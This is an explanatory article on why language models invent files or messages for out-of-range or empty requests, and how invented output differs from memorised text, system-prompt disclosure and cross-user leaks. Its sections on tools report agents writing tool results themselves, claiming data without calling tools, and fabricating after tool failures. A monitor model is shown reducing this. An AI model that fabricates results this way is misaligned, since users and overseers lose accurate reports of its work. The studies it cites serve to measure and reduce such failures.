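# When language models answer out-of-range requests: telling invented data from leaked data

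## Where a language model's text can come from

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words that plausibly follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on such models. When a user asks an assistant for something that does not exist, such as a file nobody attached or an earlier message in a chat that has just begun, it often answers that there is no such thing. Sometimes, though, it produces the supposed file or message, complete with names and dates. The user cannot see where the text came from and may reasonably worry that it belongs to somebody else.

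A request of this kind is an out-of-range input. The term also covers messages that reach the model empty, cut off or malformed.

### One request on three machines

Programmers often deal with out-of-range requests, such as asking for item -3 from a list that holds a single message. The result depends on the machine.

In the programming language Python, a negative index counts back from the end of a list. According to the Python documentation, Python adds the length of the list to the index. In a list of one message, item -1 becomes 1 − 1 = 0, which is the first and only message because Python numbers positions from zero. Item -3 becomes 1 − 3 = −2, which is not a valid position, so Python raises an IndexError. An out-of-range slice, which is a request for a range of items, doesn't raise an error. A request for positions 5 up to 10 returns an empty list, because Python trims both numbers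 to the length of the list, so neither an index nor a slice returns anything that was not in the list.

The language C makes no such check unless the programmer writes one. A C program takes the address where the array begins, steps back three items and reads whatever bytes are there. MITRE's *CWE-127*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this a buffer under-read and lists a crash or the exposure of sensitive information as likely results. The function in the entry's sample code checks that the index is smaller than the array's length but not that it is at least zero, so an index of -3 is accepted. The output may be junk or part of a password, but those bytes were in memory.

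When a user types "show me the message at index -3" into a chat with a language model, the "-3" is text that makes some continuations more likely than others. Likely continuations include an error notice and a message. The model contains no list for the number to index, so no lookup takes place.

Models show the same habit when they trace code without running it. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, had to work out what faulty programs return. One program was meant to put an 8 between the items of a list, but a bug made it repeat some of the items. GPT-4 named every operation correctly, then wrote that appending 6, 8 and 3 to [5, 8, 6] gives [5, 8, 6, 8, 3]. This result leaves out a 6 and so matches the output of a correct program. In another case, GPT-4 traced a loop that divides 27 by 3 for as long as it can, and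 stopped at 3 instead of 1. The paper leaves open, at least for the list example, whether the correct program's output influenced the error. Newer models make fewer of these errors, and many products now run code in a real interpreter, but a model without one still predicts what the output would look like.

Anything the C program prints was already in memory, but a model can produce text that didn't exist anywhere before. hCaptcha, a company that makes bot-detection software, ran into this difference while testing AI coding tools for privacy bugs. Its researchers deliberately triggered an error and got back text that closely resembled another user's coding prompt. They remarked that the output alone is often enough to prove a leak in a non-generative service, but it was not enough in this case.

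### How a model produces a reply

A model works on tokens, chunks of text that can be a word, part of a word or a single character. In Anthropic's *Glossary*, the developer of Claude puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its own models. At each step the model takes all the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. For a reply of n tokens x₁ … xₙ that follows a text c, the probability of the whole reply is

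P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in this product stands for whether the message exists. Its absence counts only so far as it shifts the probabilities.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that after the request for item -3 a model assigns a 70% probability to "There", as in "There is no such message", and 20% to "Here", as in "Here is the message". It will then sample "Here" one time in five. When it does, the most likely continuation is a message, because the text has already begun to introduce one.

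Developers call this draw "sampling" and can adjust it. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. A low temperature keeps the reply close to the most probable wording, and raising it lets in rarer words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a second control, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Even at temperature zero, identical inputs can produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's glossary. A user who asks twice for item -3 may therefore get two different messages, or a message the first time and an apology the second.

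The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterwards. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document but is not very good at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on conversations, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and training favours the kind they ranked higher. These steps can make the model more likely to reply "There is no such message", though training can also reward a confident guess.

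Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so what one customer types at noon cannot reach another customer through the weights at one o'clock. It can reach other customers later if the provider trains a new model on customers' chats.

### The text and software around the model

A model's only source of text besides its weights is the context window, which is all the text the model is given for one reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's larger models. The weights keep no record of the conversation, so the software supplies the earlier turns, including the model's own replies, again with each new message.

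Users see only part of the text a model receives, and a chat that looks one message long can have a good deal of text before that message. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The software may add saved memory from earlier chats, documents retrieved by a search, and the results of any tools the model has used. For some Claude models, it also inserts a tag with the token budget at the start and, after each tool call, a line with the number of tokens used so far, such as 35,000 out of 1,000,000.

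A message can also be on the user's screen but missing from the model's context window. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns as the window fills, and some software replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary. A user who asks for a missing message is making an out-of-range request without knowing it.

Inside the context window, a conversation is one long string of tokens. *Chat templates*, a developers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that these models "continue a sequence of tokens" whether or not they are trained for chat. A chat template converts a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), into this string and adds markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse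 with the wrong ones. In many templates, the final marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The markers in these examples identify the speaker and the boundary of each message, but they don't number the messages. If a user asks for the third message from the end, the model has to work out which one that is from the order of the turns. Good models can often do this when the message exists, but they do it by predicting text, without an equivalent of Python's check on the length of the list.

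Everything else belongs to the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model. It routes each request to a machine, fetches documents, keeps caches (temporary copies of data it expects to need again) and writes logs. Faults here can change a reply without changing the weights. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and in August 2025 a misconfiguration on one of them gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit. Some people who wrote in English found a Thai greeting or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Anthropic traced these to the faulty probabilities, which are enough to explain them without a leak from another customer's chat, though a reader could easily mistake them for one. A separate bug sent requests to the wrong group of servers, affecting 16% of the requests to one model in the worst hour. The company says this made answers worse and doesn't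 mention any customer's data reaching another customer. Both explanations are the company's own, and only the company has the logs.

### Four origins for one passage

A surprising passage may be a fabrication, which is text the model composes without reproducing any particular source. Many writers call this hallucination or confabulation. Fabrication comes from the model's weights and ordinary sampling, and it is made of familiar patterns, so it can look much like a real document. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained of unfamiliar code in the middle of an answer. A staff member checked the session's logs, found no other account connected with it, and attributed the code to generic template code from training patterns. The logs are good evidence that the code did not come from another user's session, but it is the employee's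 judgement that the code was generic and not copied from a particular page in the training data. Specialists can also mistake fabricated text for a leak. The security researcher requilence (2025) reported a leak of someone else's data, then retracted the claim after OpenAI explained that the model had received an empty input.

Leak is the umbrella word for the remaining origins, all of which involve text that existed before the reply.

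Memorised text is training text that the model can reproduce exactly, or nearly so, from its weights. The weights can make each correct next token so probable that sampling reproduces the passage, even though they don't store it as a file. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce a particular 100-token passage word for word about 37% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance drops to roughly one in 10³⁰. A private person may have written a memorised passage, but the model learned it in training, perhaps years ago, and not from anyone's current chat.

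Context disclosure is output that repeats material from the model's context window that the user was not meant to see or did not expect. For example, a user might open a new chat, ask for an earlier message and receive a paragraph of the operator's system prompt. That text is real and did come before the user's message. Disclosed text can be confidential to the operator, or it can be the user's own, from a saved memory they had forgotten.

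A cross-user leak is output that contains another customer's data because the software around the model failed to keep sessions apart. The model itself need not be involved. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a 2023 case in which some people saw the titles of other people's chats. ChatGPT's servers fetched user information from a cache over shared connections. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its response stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. Usually this produced an error, but if the leftover response happened to match the type of data the new request called for, it was accepted as valid.

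Mixed output is a reply whose parts have different origins, such as an invented letter that includes the user's real name and employer, which the model took from saved memory. The real details make the invented ones more believable. A possible example appears in a New York Times correction that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. A reporter had printed an AI tool's wording as a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The corrected article quotes a speech that Poilievre did give, but he did not call politicians who changed allegiance "turncoats" in that speech. Readers therefore have to judge the origin of each part of a passage separately, because a correct name is not evidence that the sentence around it is genuine.

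Typing a request for item -3 changes the text in the window, and so the probabilities of the next tokens. The index is not a memory address, so it cannot by itself make the model read someone else's memory the way the C program does. The returned message is real only if the model memorised it, it was already in the window, or a fault in the serving system delivered it. Serving software can have memory errors, but the index in such an error comes from the software's bookkeeping, not from a sentence in a chat.

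Server software can use a number as an address for stored data. *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (Bouman, 2025) reports a flaw that worked this way. When a user edited a prompt, Meta's servers gave the prompt and its reply a unique number. Sandeep Hodkasia, who runs a security firm, changed that number in his browser's network traffic, and the servers returned another person's prompt and reply because they didn't check who was requesting them. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. If he had typed the same number into the chat box, it would have gone to the model as text. The distinction is less clear in products that give the model a tool for fetching stored messages by number. In those products, the model can use the "-3" in a user's sentence as the index in a real query, and the result depends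 on what the tool checks.

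## Why an out-of-range request gets an invented answer

Few people ask for message -3 in a chat that holds one message. Many have asked an assistant to summarise a document and forgotten to attach it, which puts the model in much the same position. Out-of-range inputs come in several kinds:

- An impossible index, such as message -3, or page 40 of a twelve-page document.
- A missing section or attachment, such as the forgotten document.
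- A false premise. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write requests about objects absent from a photograph. The instructions to o1 give the example of an electric stove with no cookware on it, and a request for the steps to pick up the frying pan on the front-left burner.
- A rare or corrupted token, such as characters garbled by a bad file conversion. If a token hardly ever occurred in training, the model learned little about what should follow it.
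- Silent audio, such as a recording of an empty room that goes to a speech-transcription model.

Empty and unfinished messages belong on the list too.

Some out-of-range requests are easier for a model to detect than others. If the whole chat is in the context window, the model has the information to work out that message -3 does not exist. A question about a non-existent book is harder to detect, because the weights don't contain a complete catalogue of books, and an unfamiliar title may belong to a real but obscure one.

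### Where an error could come from

Software can check a request before passing it to the model (input validation), as an upload form does when it rejects a submission with no file. A real interpreter or another tool can also raise an error while carrying out the request. If neither does, the model can still reply that the item does not exist.

A chat box accepts nearly any text, so it won't reject a request for message -3. If the product also has no interpreter or message-fetching tool to return an error, the request will be caught only if the model itself identifies it as out of range.

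*CIBench* (2024), which tests models that have a working code interpreter, includes an example where the interpreter returned an error instead of an invented answer. The task was to build a vocabulary from a text and display the index of the word "happy". The model's code used a variable, vocab, that it had never defined, so the interpreter stopped and returned a NameError that named the variable and pointed to the line. A model that only predicts the output of this code might also write a NameError if it notices the missing definition. But the user asked for the index of a word, so a plausible number would fit the conversation too.

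Predicting a program's output instead of running it can be useful. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models what code would print in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python 3.7 except that its lists start at position 1. Someone would have to rewrite a standard Python interpreter to make it follow that rule, but a model can try to follow it because the rule is just another sentence in the prompt. For the same reason, nothing forces the model to follow the rule, or to follow Python's own rules when a user writes "act as a Python interpreter".

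Models can still invent data when they have a real tool. Many agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) write a request for a tool and then a marker word such as "Observation". The software is supposed to stop the model at that word and insert the tool's real result. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites one bug report in which the model ran past the marker and wrote the result itself, and another in which a model claimed to have data without calling the tool. These reports show that this can happen, but not how often. A transcript can mislead readers when an invented result appears exactly where a real one would.

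### How training on true text can still produce false text

A model trained only on true statements would still produce some false ones, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their argument links writing valid text to the seemingly easier task of reading a text and deciding whether it is valid.

Take all the plausible texts that a model might write and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then build a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model can take this quiz without any extra training. Its answer counts as "valid" when it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

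error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is a correction that is usually small.

The factor of two arises because errors fill only half the quiz. They are all equally likely, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. If the model gives a false text a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, that probability is more than twice the text's share of the quiz.

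The model can also fail the quiz by giving valid texts too little probability. The valid texts below the cutoff get at most 1/|E| each, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes. If the model puts as much probability below the cutoff as the training data does, the rest must go to errors. This step assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that the texts above the cutoff have about the same total probability in the model as in the training data. Pre-training tends to make the gap between those two totals, δ, small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

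Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday never appears in the training data and that the model must name a date. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the quiz's cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid items but none of the errors, for a quiz error rate of one half. The formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks one of 365 dates at random is wrong.

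Real models do something similar. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their theory also covers facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been through pre-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

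Unlike a question about a birthday, a request for message -3 doesn't require any fact from the training data. The model only has to count the turns in the conversation to see that the message is missing. A closer comparison is another example from the same paper, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute failures like V3's mainly to a poor model for the task. They also list unfamiliar prompts as a cause of error, and requests for negative message numbers are presumably rare in training data.

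The theory explains why a model has no general guarantee against plausible errors, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will invent message -3. The version that includes prompts assumes that the training data consist of valid dialogues with the same mix of prompts the model later receives. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where it doesn't hold.

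The meaning of "error" also varies within this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Even so, errors are not inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A system that answered a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of language.

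### Why further training doesn't stop the guessing

Post-training can teach a model to say "There is no such message", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making.

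A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so guessing helps only when the model's confidence is above t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for a guess at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
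|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

The same team tested the effect of scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. As a simple remedy for wrong answers, they had each model answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, but correct answers fell too, from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at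 accuracy would reject the remedy for both models.

Writing the scoring rule into the question improved the scores of all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. These results are good evidence that the models were overconfident on obscure facts and that accuracy scores can hide this. Whether benchmark scoring caused the overconfidence hasn't been tested directly, since nobody trained a model under each scoring rule and compared the results.

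The scoring argument is weaker for message -3. An invented message has practically no chance of being right, so guessing scores no better than abstaining, and a grader who knew the length of the chat would give full marks to "There is no such message". Scoring can only encourage invention indirectly, by training models to guess on questions that have answers until they also guess on requests that don't. That seems plausible to me only if the model fails to tell the two apart, and the experiment with factual questions doesn't test this.

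### A brake that familiarity can release

Unlike the statistical account, interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers questions about people. They found a group of features (patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can associate with a concept) that promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…".

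These "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates other features, linked to familiar people and known answers, which suppress the default, and the model replies "Basketball". The unknown name Michael Batkin activates no such features, so the default stays on and the model says it has no record of him. When the researchers supplied the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat format, the model continued with pickleball, a guess it could already make but that post-training had taught it to withhold in chat.

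The researchers then boosted the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied as if it were unsure.

The model's default of declining to answer can also fail without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiarity features, which dampened the default enough for the model to answer even though it couldn't name one of his papers. Strongly suppressing those features made the model decline to answer.

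Something similar may happen with message -3. "Message", "chat" and "show me" are all familiar, and nothing in the request resembles an unknown name. If that familiarity weakens the default, the model will write a message. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned people's names and did not examine how a model detects that a file or message is missing. They also covered only a handful of prompts on one model. The interventions had to be strong to produce these effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

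### Tests with missing examples and invented subjects

Several groups have tested models on material that isn't there. In these experiments, no one asked a chat model for a message at a negative index, so applying the results to message -3 means extrapolating from the nearest cases.

The closest early case is null-shot prompting. Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024), in *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, told models to do a task using the "Examples" section of the prompt, though the prompt had no such section. They tried this on eight models, now long superseded, and for six of them compared scores on eight datasets with and without the instruction.

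Gemini Pro's chat version improved by 44.62% relative to its ordinary score on one set of arithmetic problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 33.94%. But GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 24.06% on a test of common sense, and Gemini Pro's fell by about 64% on a trivia test. Taveekitworachai and colleagues interpreted a rise as a sign that the model had hallucinated useful examples, and suggested using the method to measure hallucination.

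The scores don't support that reading very well. PaLM 2, a Google model, improved on seven of the eight datasets, yet it tended to answer multiple-choice questions with a single character, which left no room for an invented example. The instruction may have made the prompt look more like the worked exercises in the model's training data. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also suspect that Gemini Pro's scores fell because it refused some tasks for lack of examples. If so, the drop is what the scoring argument would predict.

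A long, orderly list does not show that a model had a source for it. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) used questions that call for a list of answers and replaced the subject of each with an invented one, such as a plausible Japanese name for a creator of anime, so no correct list existed. Some base models kept writing until they ran out of their allotted tokens, and some of these went on to new lists on other topics. The researchers therefore had to decide where the answer ended before they could count the false items.

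### Tests with missing images

Missing images are a closer match for a missing attachment. *MIRAGE* (2026) sent models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no X-ray and no hint that one was missing. The "mirage rate" is the percentage of replies that, in GPT-5's judgement, neither acknowledged the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The X-ray question combines two problems, a missing image and a presupposed fracture, and users' real questions often combine problems in the same way.

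*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives sample answers to one such question, which asked which of four things was visible in an image, although there was no image. GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2 all chose a person's arm. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, Mistral Medium chose a building, and Qwen Max answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not among the options. This was a harsh test because the question demanded a single phrase, which left little room to say that the image was missing. Still, the answers show that several models can agree on an invented detail, so asking a second model is a poor way to check the first.

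*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes invented answers about missing images to training, where a question about an image always comes with a matching image, so the model never learns what to do without one. When the image is missing, the model invents the one that its training data make most likely for that question. Training images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy, and the invented ones tend to be noteworthy too. By analogy, an invented message -3 should look more like the messages people quote and publish, with a request or a deadline, than like the "ok, thanks" common in real chats.

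The answers can be correct. In that study, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. Luck could explain some of this, since five independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time. Having the image raised accuracy by as little as 1.2 percentage points in one of the study's ten subject areas and by as much as 77.3 in another. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes confident and often correct answers as typical of the effect, so a correct detail is weak evidence that the model had the image.

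Models can also neglect an image they are given. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used pictures of objects without an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines, and found that models consistently reported the part as present. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers deleted three quarters of the image tokens at random before two small models answered yes-or-no questions about what a picture contained, and accuracy fell by only about 3%. That small drop may only mean that a quarter of the tokens is enough to recognise a large object, so the missing-part result is better evidence that expectation can override the input.

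Transcribing silent audio is comparable to reading a picture that has no legible text. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has 800 test images in eight categories of 100. In three categories, the prompts ask the model to transcribe text that is blank, blurred or gibberish, and in three others they ask for the time when the picture doesn't show it. The researchers vary the tone of the request because wording that pressures a model can lead it to supply the missing text. A transcription model given silence is likewise expected to produce words when there are none to transcribe. But speech models process sound and are trained differently, so the image results can't be used to estimate how often they invent words.

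### Tests with missing tools and failed tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models in two situations where they could not get the data they needed. In one, the model had no tools but had to answer questions such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The study counted making up a clock function and its output as a hallucination. It found that strengthening a model's reasoning made it invent tools more often.

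Reasoning helped in the letter-counting example, though, because a model can get the answer by spelling out DEEPSEEK. It can't work out the time in Park Forest Village by reasoning. The request for message -3 combines both kinds of task. A model can work out that the chat has only one message, but it can't recover the text of an earlier one. If it doesn't count the messages, reasoning may make its invented answer more convincing.

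Even tools that exist can fail, and the usual tests of agents can miss whether the agent then makes up a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most of these tests score task completion, so an agent that invents a result gets the same mark as one that truthfully reports the failed call if neither reaches the correct answer. The study's own benchmark scores whether the report was true. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looks at agents that describe a tool's output without having called any tool, and relates this to the design of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The same model may therefore do this more often in some products than in others.

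*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with realistic faults, including a locked database, a truncated query result and a permission denied by the operating system. Fabrication began when the agent first received faulty data and accepted it without noticing the problem, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal. The researchers then added a second language model as a monitor, which checked the agent's work against the structured output of the tools and told it what to correct. With the monitor, the agent fabricated less and recovered correctly more often. In a plain chat about message -3, the only record to check against is the conversation itself, and the software around the model would have to check its length.

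## What models write when the message is empty or unfinished

Unlike a request for message -3, an empty message doesn't indicate what kind of text the user wants. An unfinished message leaves the model to fill in the rest. Chat models often reply with a request for clarification. Sometimes, though, they produce a long document or a question that reads as if someone else had typed it, and several people have suspected that such text came from other customers.

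### Continuing text instead of answering it

A model is much more likely to treat a few stray words as a message when they come with the markers of the chat template. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) left out the markers and gave 16 open models short openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and sometimes only punctuation. The models wrote program code, maths problems, fiction and Bible commentary. When the researchers put the markers back, the models often asked what the user would like to discuss.

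The topics varied by model family. Programming and mathematics made up over half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote, Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature and psychology, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou chose open models so that no hidden system prompt could influence the text. Context disclosure is therefore a poor explanation when a model continues the word "Actually," with exam questions.

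Memorised text is harder to rule out. Given a nearly empty prompt, a DeepSeek model wrote a record of a conversation, with a maths question labelled as the human's and a solution labelled as GPT's. Kwon and Zou leave open whether the model reproduced a training record or invented one. Some models also wrote links to personal social media accounts. Many of the links led nowhere, but one Llama sample contained Facebook and Instagram links that worked in January 2026, so at least those links were probably memorised.

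Base models also tend to run past the end of an answer. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) asked base models for stories and explanations, using the labels "Instruction:" and "Response:" because these models have no chat template. Some models finished the answer and then made up another instruction, which in a chat would be the user's next message, so the researchers cut each output at the first new label.

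### Writing the user's side of a chat

A chat model can also write users' messages, because its post-training consists largely of conversations that include both sides. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this ability to make training data in *Magpie*. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote the kind of message a user would send, then ended the turn. The researchers put that message into a complete template and had the same model answer it.

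In the notation used earlier, the context c is just the opening marker, and P(x | c) is the model's probability distribution over user messages. Each run draws a new message from it. Xu and colleagues collected 4 million messages with answers this way. Generating the first 3 million messages took about an hour and a half on a server with four graphics processors. Over half of the messages in the set they categorised were requests for information, and others were requests for creative writing, advice, plans or help with maths.

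The researchers ran the model on their own server with no customers involved, so the experiment shows that a model can produce millions of realistic requests even when no fault is mixing up users' sessions.

It is less clear where the model learned to do this. Developers often train a chat model to predict only the assistant's words, with the user's turn included as context. Magpie worked even on models trained this way. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models retain an implicit memory of what instructions look like. Pre-training may also contribute, since the web is full of questions. Meta has not released its post-training conversations, so outsiders can't count how many of the 4 million messages repeat one from that data. The next section covers recovering such data.

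A model that writes as the user in the middle of a chat often repeats earlier text from that chat. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. At temperature zero, the models usually repeated the original question, set a new task, or carried on as the assistant, and rarely reacted to the answer. On a set of school maths problems, one Qwen model never wrote a genuine follow-up at temperature zero, but did so 22% of the time at temperature one. A strange request that a model writes in a long chat may therefore be copied from the user's earlier messages.

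When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, genuine follow-ups to the maths problems became much more common. After one cut, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer." in the user's turn. Models can evidently detect that a text is unfinished, and what they write next depends on whose turn they are continuing.

Invented users don't write quite like real ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared ordinary chat models told to play a user with models trained for that role. The ordinary models were much worse at predicting the messages real people had sent, especially the first message of a conversation. This is a statistical difference over many messages, so a reader may not notice it in a single strange prompt.

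### Replies to empty prompts in 2023

People have suspected since at least 2023 that empty prompts expose other people's chats. That year, tane.dev's *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* described a bug that sent empty prompts to OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The API still returned replies. One gave an opinion on whether South Korea should ban tattoos, another began "Yes, it's possible" and discussed attraction to fictional characters, and a third listed the ten most-used emojis.

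The developer built a bot that posted a new reply every hour, and came to believe that a large proportion of the replies were meant for other users. The developer acknowledged that they might instead be hallucinations or random training data. It was reasonable to suspect a leak, because OpenAI's caching fault had shown some people the titles of other people's chats weeks earlier.

If the software sent an empty user turn and then opened the assistant's turn, one would expect an answer without a question. The model has to write an answer, and most answers in its training respond to something. The published examples deal with ordinary topics and contain no private details, so they give no particular reason to suspect a leak. But they can't rule one out, since only OpenAI could compare the replies with what other customers had asked at the time.

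Other developers saw the same behaviour without suspecting a leak. In *API completion for small questions are random code*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that GPT-3 returned long random text for tiny prompts and sometimes for no prompt. In *Maybe Bug*, another thread there, a user sent the word "test" to text-davinci-003, an older model that simply continued text, and received machine-learning code. Someone replied that gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, answered the same word with a greeting and an offer of help.

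Microsoft investigated a similar complaint about its hosted version of gpt-3.5-turbo. In *i am getting very strange completions on prompt to* (2023), an employee attributed the erratic output to prompts sent without the chat format, and said that proper results began once the format changed. This is better evidence than a guess in a forum, because someone changed the suspected cause and the problem went away. The employee said the customer also had another problem, which Microsoft was still investigating.

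Empty fields other than the message can have a similar effect. A user in *Gpt-3.5-turbo BROKEN* showed two versions of the model calling undefined functions after the software sent an empty list of tools. The user blamed post-training, where a list of tools would normally contain at least one.

### Three hyphens and Claude Opus 5

The most detailed evidence on a commercial model comes from July and August 2026. On 27 July, users of the social network X reported strange replies from Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5. One of them noticed that a divider of spaced hyphens triggered the behaviour, and suggested that Claude was treating the user's turn as unfinished. His screenshots showed replies that began with a colon, as if continuing someone else's sentence.

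A blogger investigated the next day and published the results on Austin's Nerdy Things in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. The blogger's own message, which contained only three hyphens, had produced a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol. For the study, the blogger made 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running various companies' models, and then 720 through Anthropic's API.

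The first step was to find which messages worked as triggers. Most of them are symbols in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which two hash signs start a heading and three hyphens draw a line across the page. The table gives the average reply length in a run of 72 calls.

| Whole message | Mean reply (tokens) | Blogger's description |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | Triggers |
| `----------` | 1,399 | Triggers |
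| `---` | 1,326 | Triggers |
| `___` | 666 | Triggers |
| `===` | 464 | Triggers |
| `***` | 254 | Triggers |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84–223 | Nothing unusual |
| `--` | 96 | Says the message looks empty |
| `-` | 91 | Says the message looks empty |
| `hi` | 34 | Normal reply |

These averages are rough because each message got only about five calls, if the 72 calls were spread evenly. Ten identical calls with three hyphens returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens. One reply of 4,867 tokens adds nearly 1,000 to an average over five calls, so the order of the triggers could easily change in another run. The average for three asterisks hardly differs from those for the messages that had no effect.

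The blogger concluded that valid Markdown triggers the behaviour, since three hyphens make a horizontal line and two do not. The table only partly fits this rule. In standard Markdown, `===` has no special meaning without a line of text above it, yet it triggered the behaviour. A lone `-`, `1.` or `>` is valid Markdown (an empty list item or quotation), but none of these triggered it. A looser explanation is that the triggers resemble the headings and dividers people put between parts of a document, where more text normally follows.

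### Continuing the user's last word

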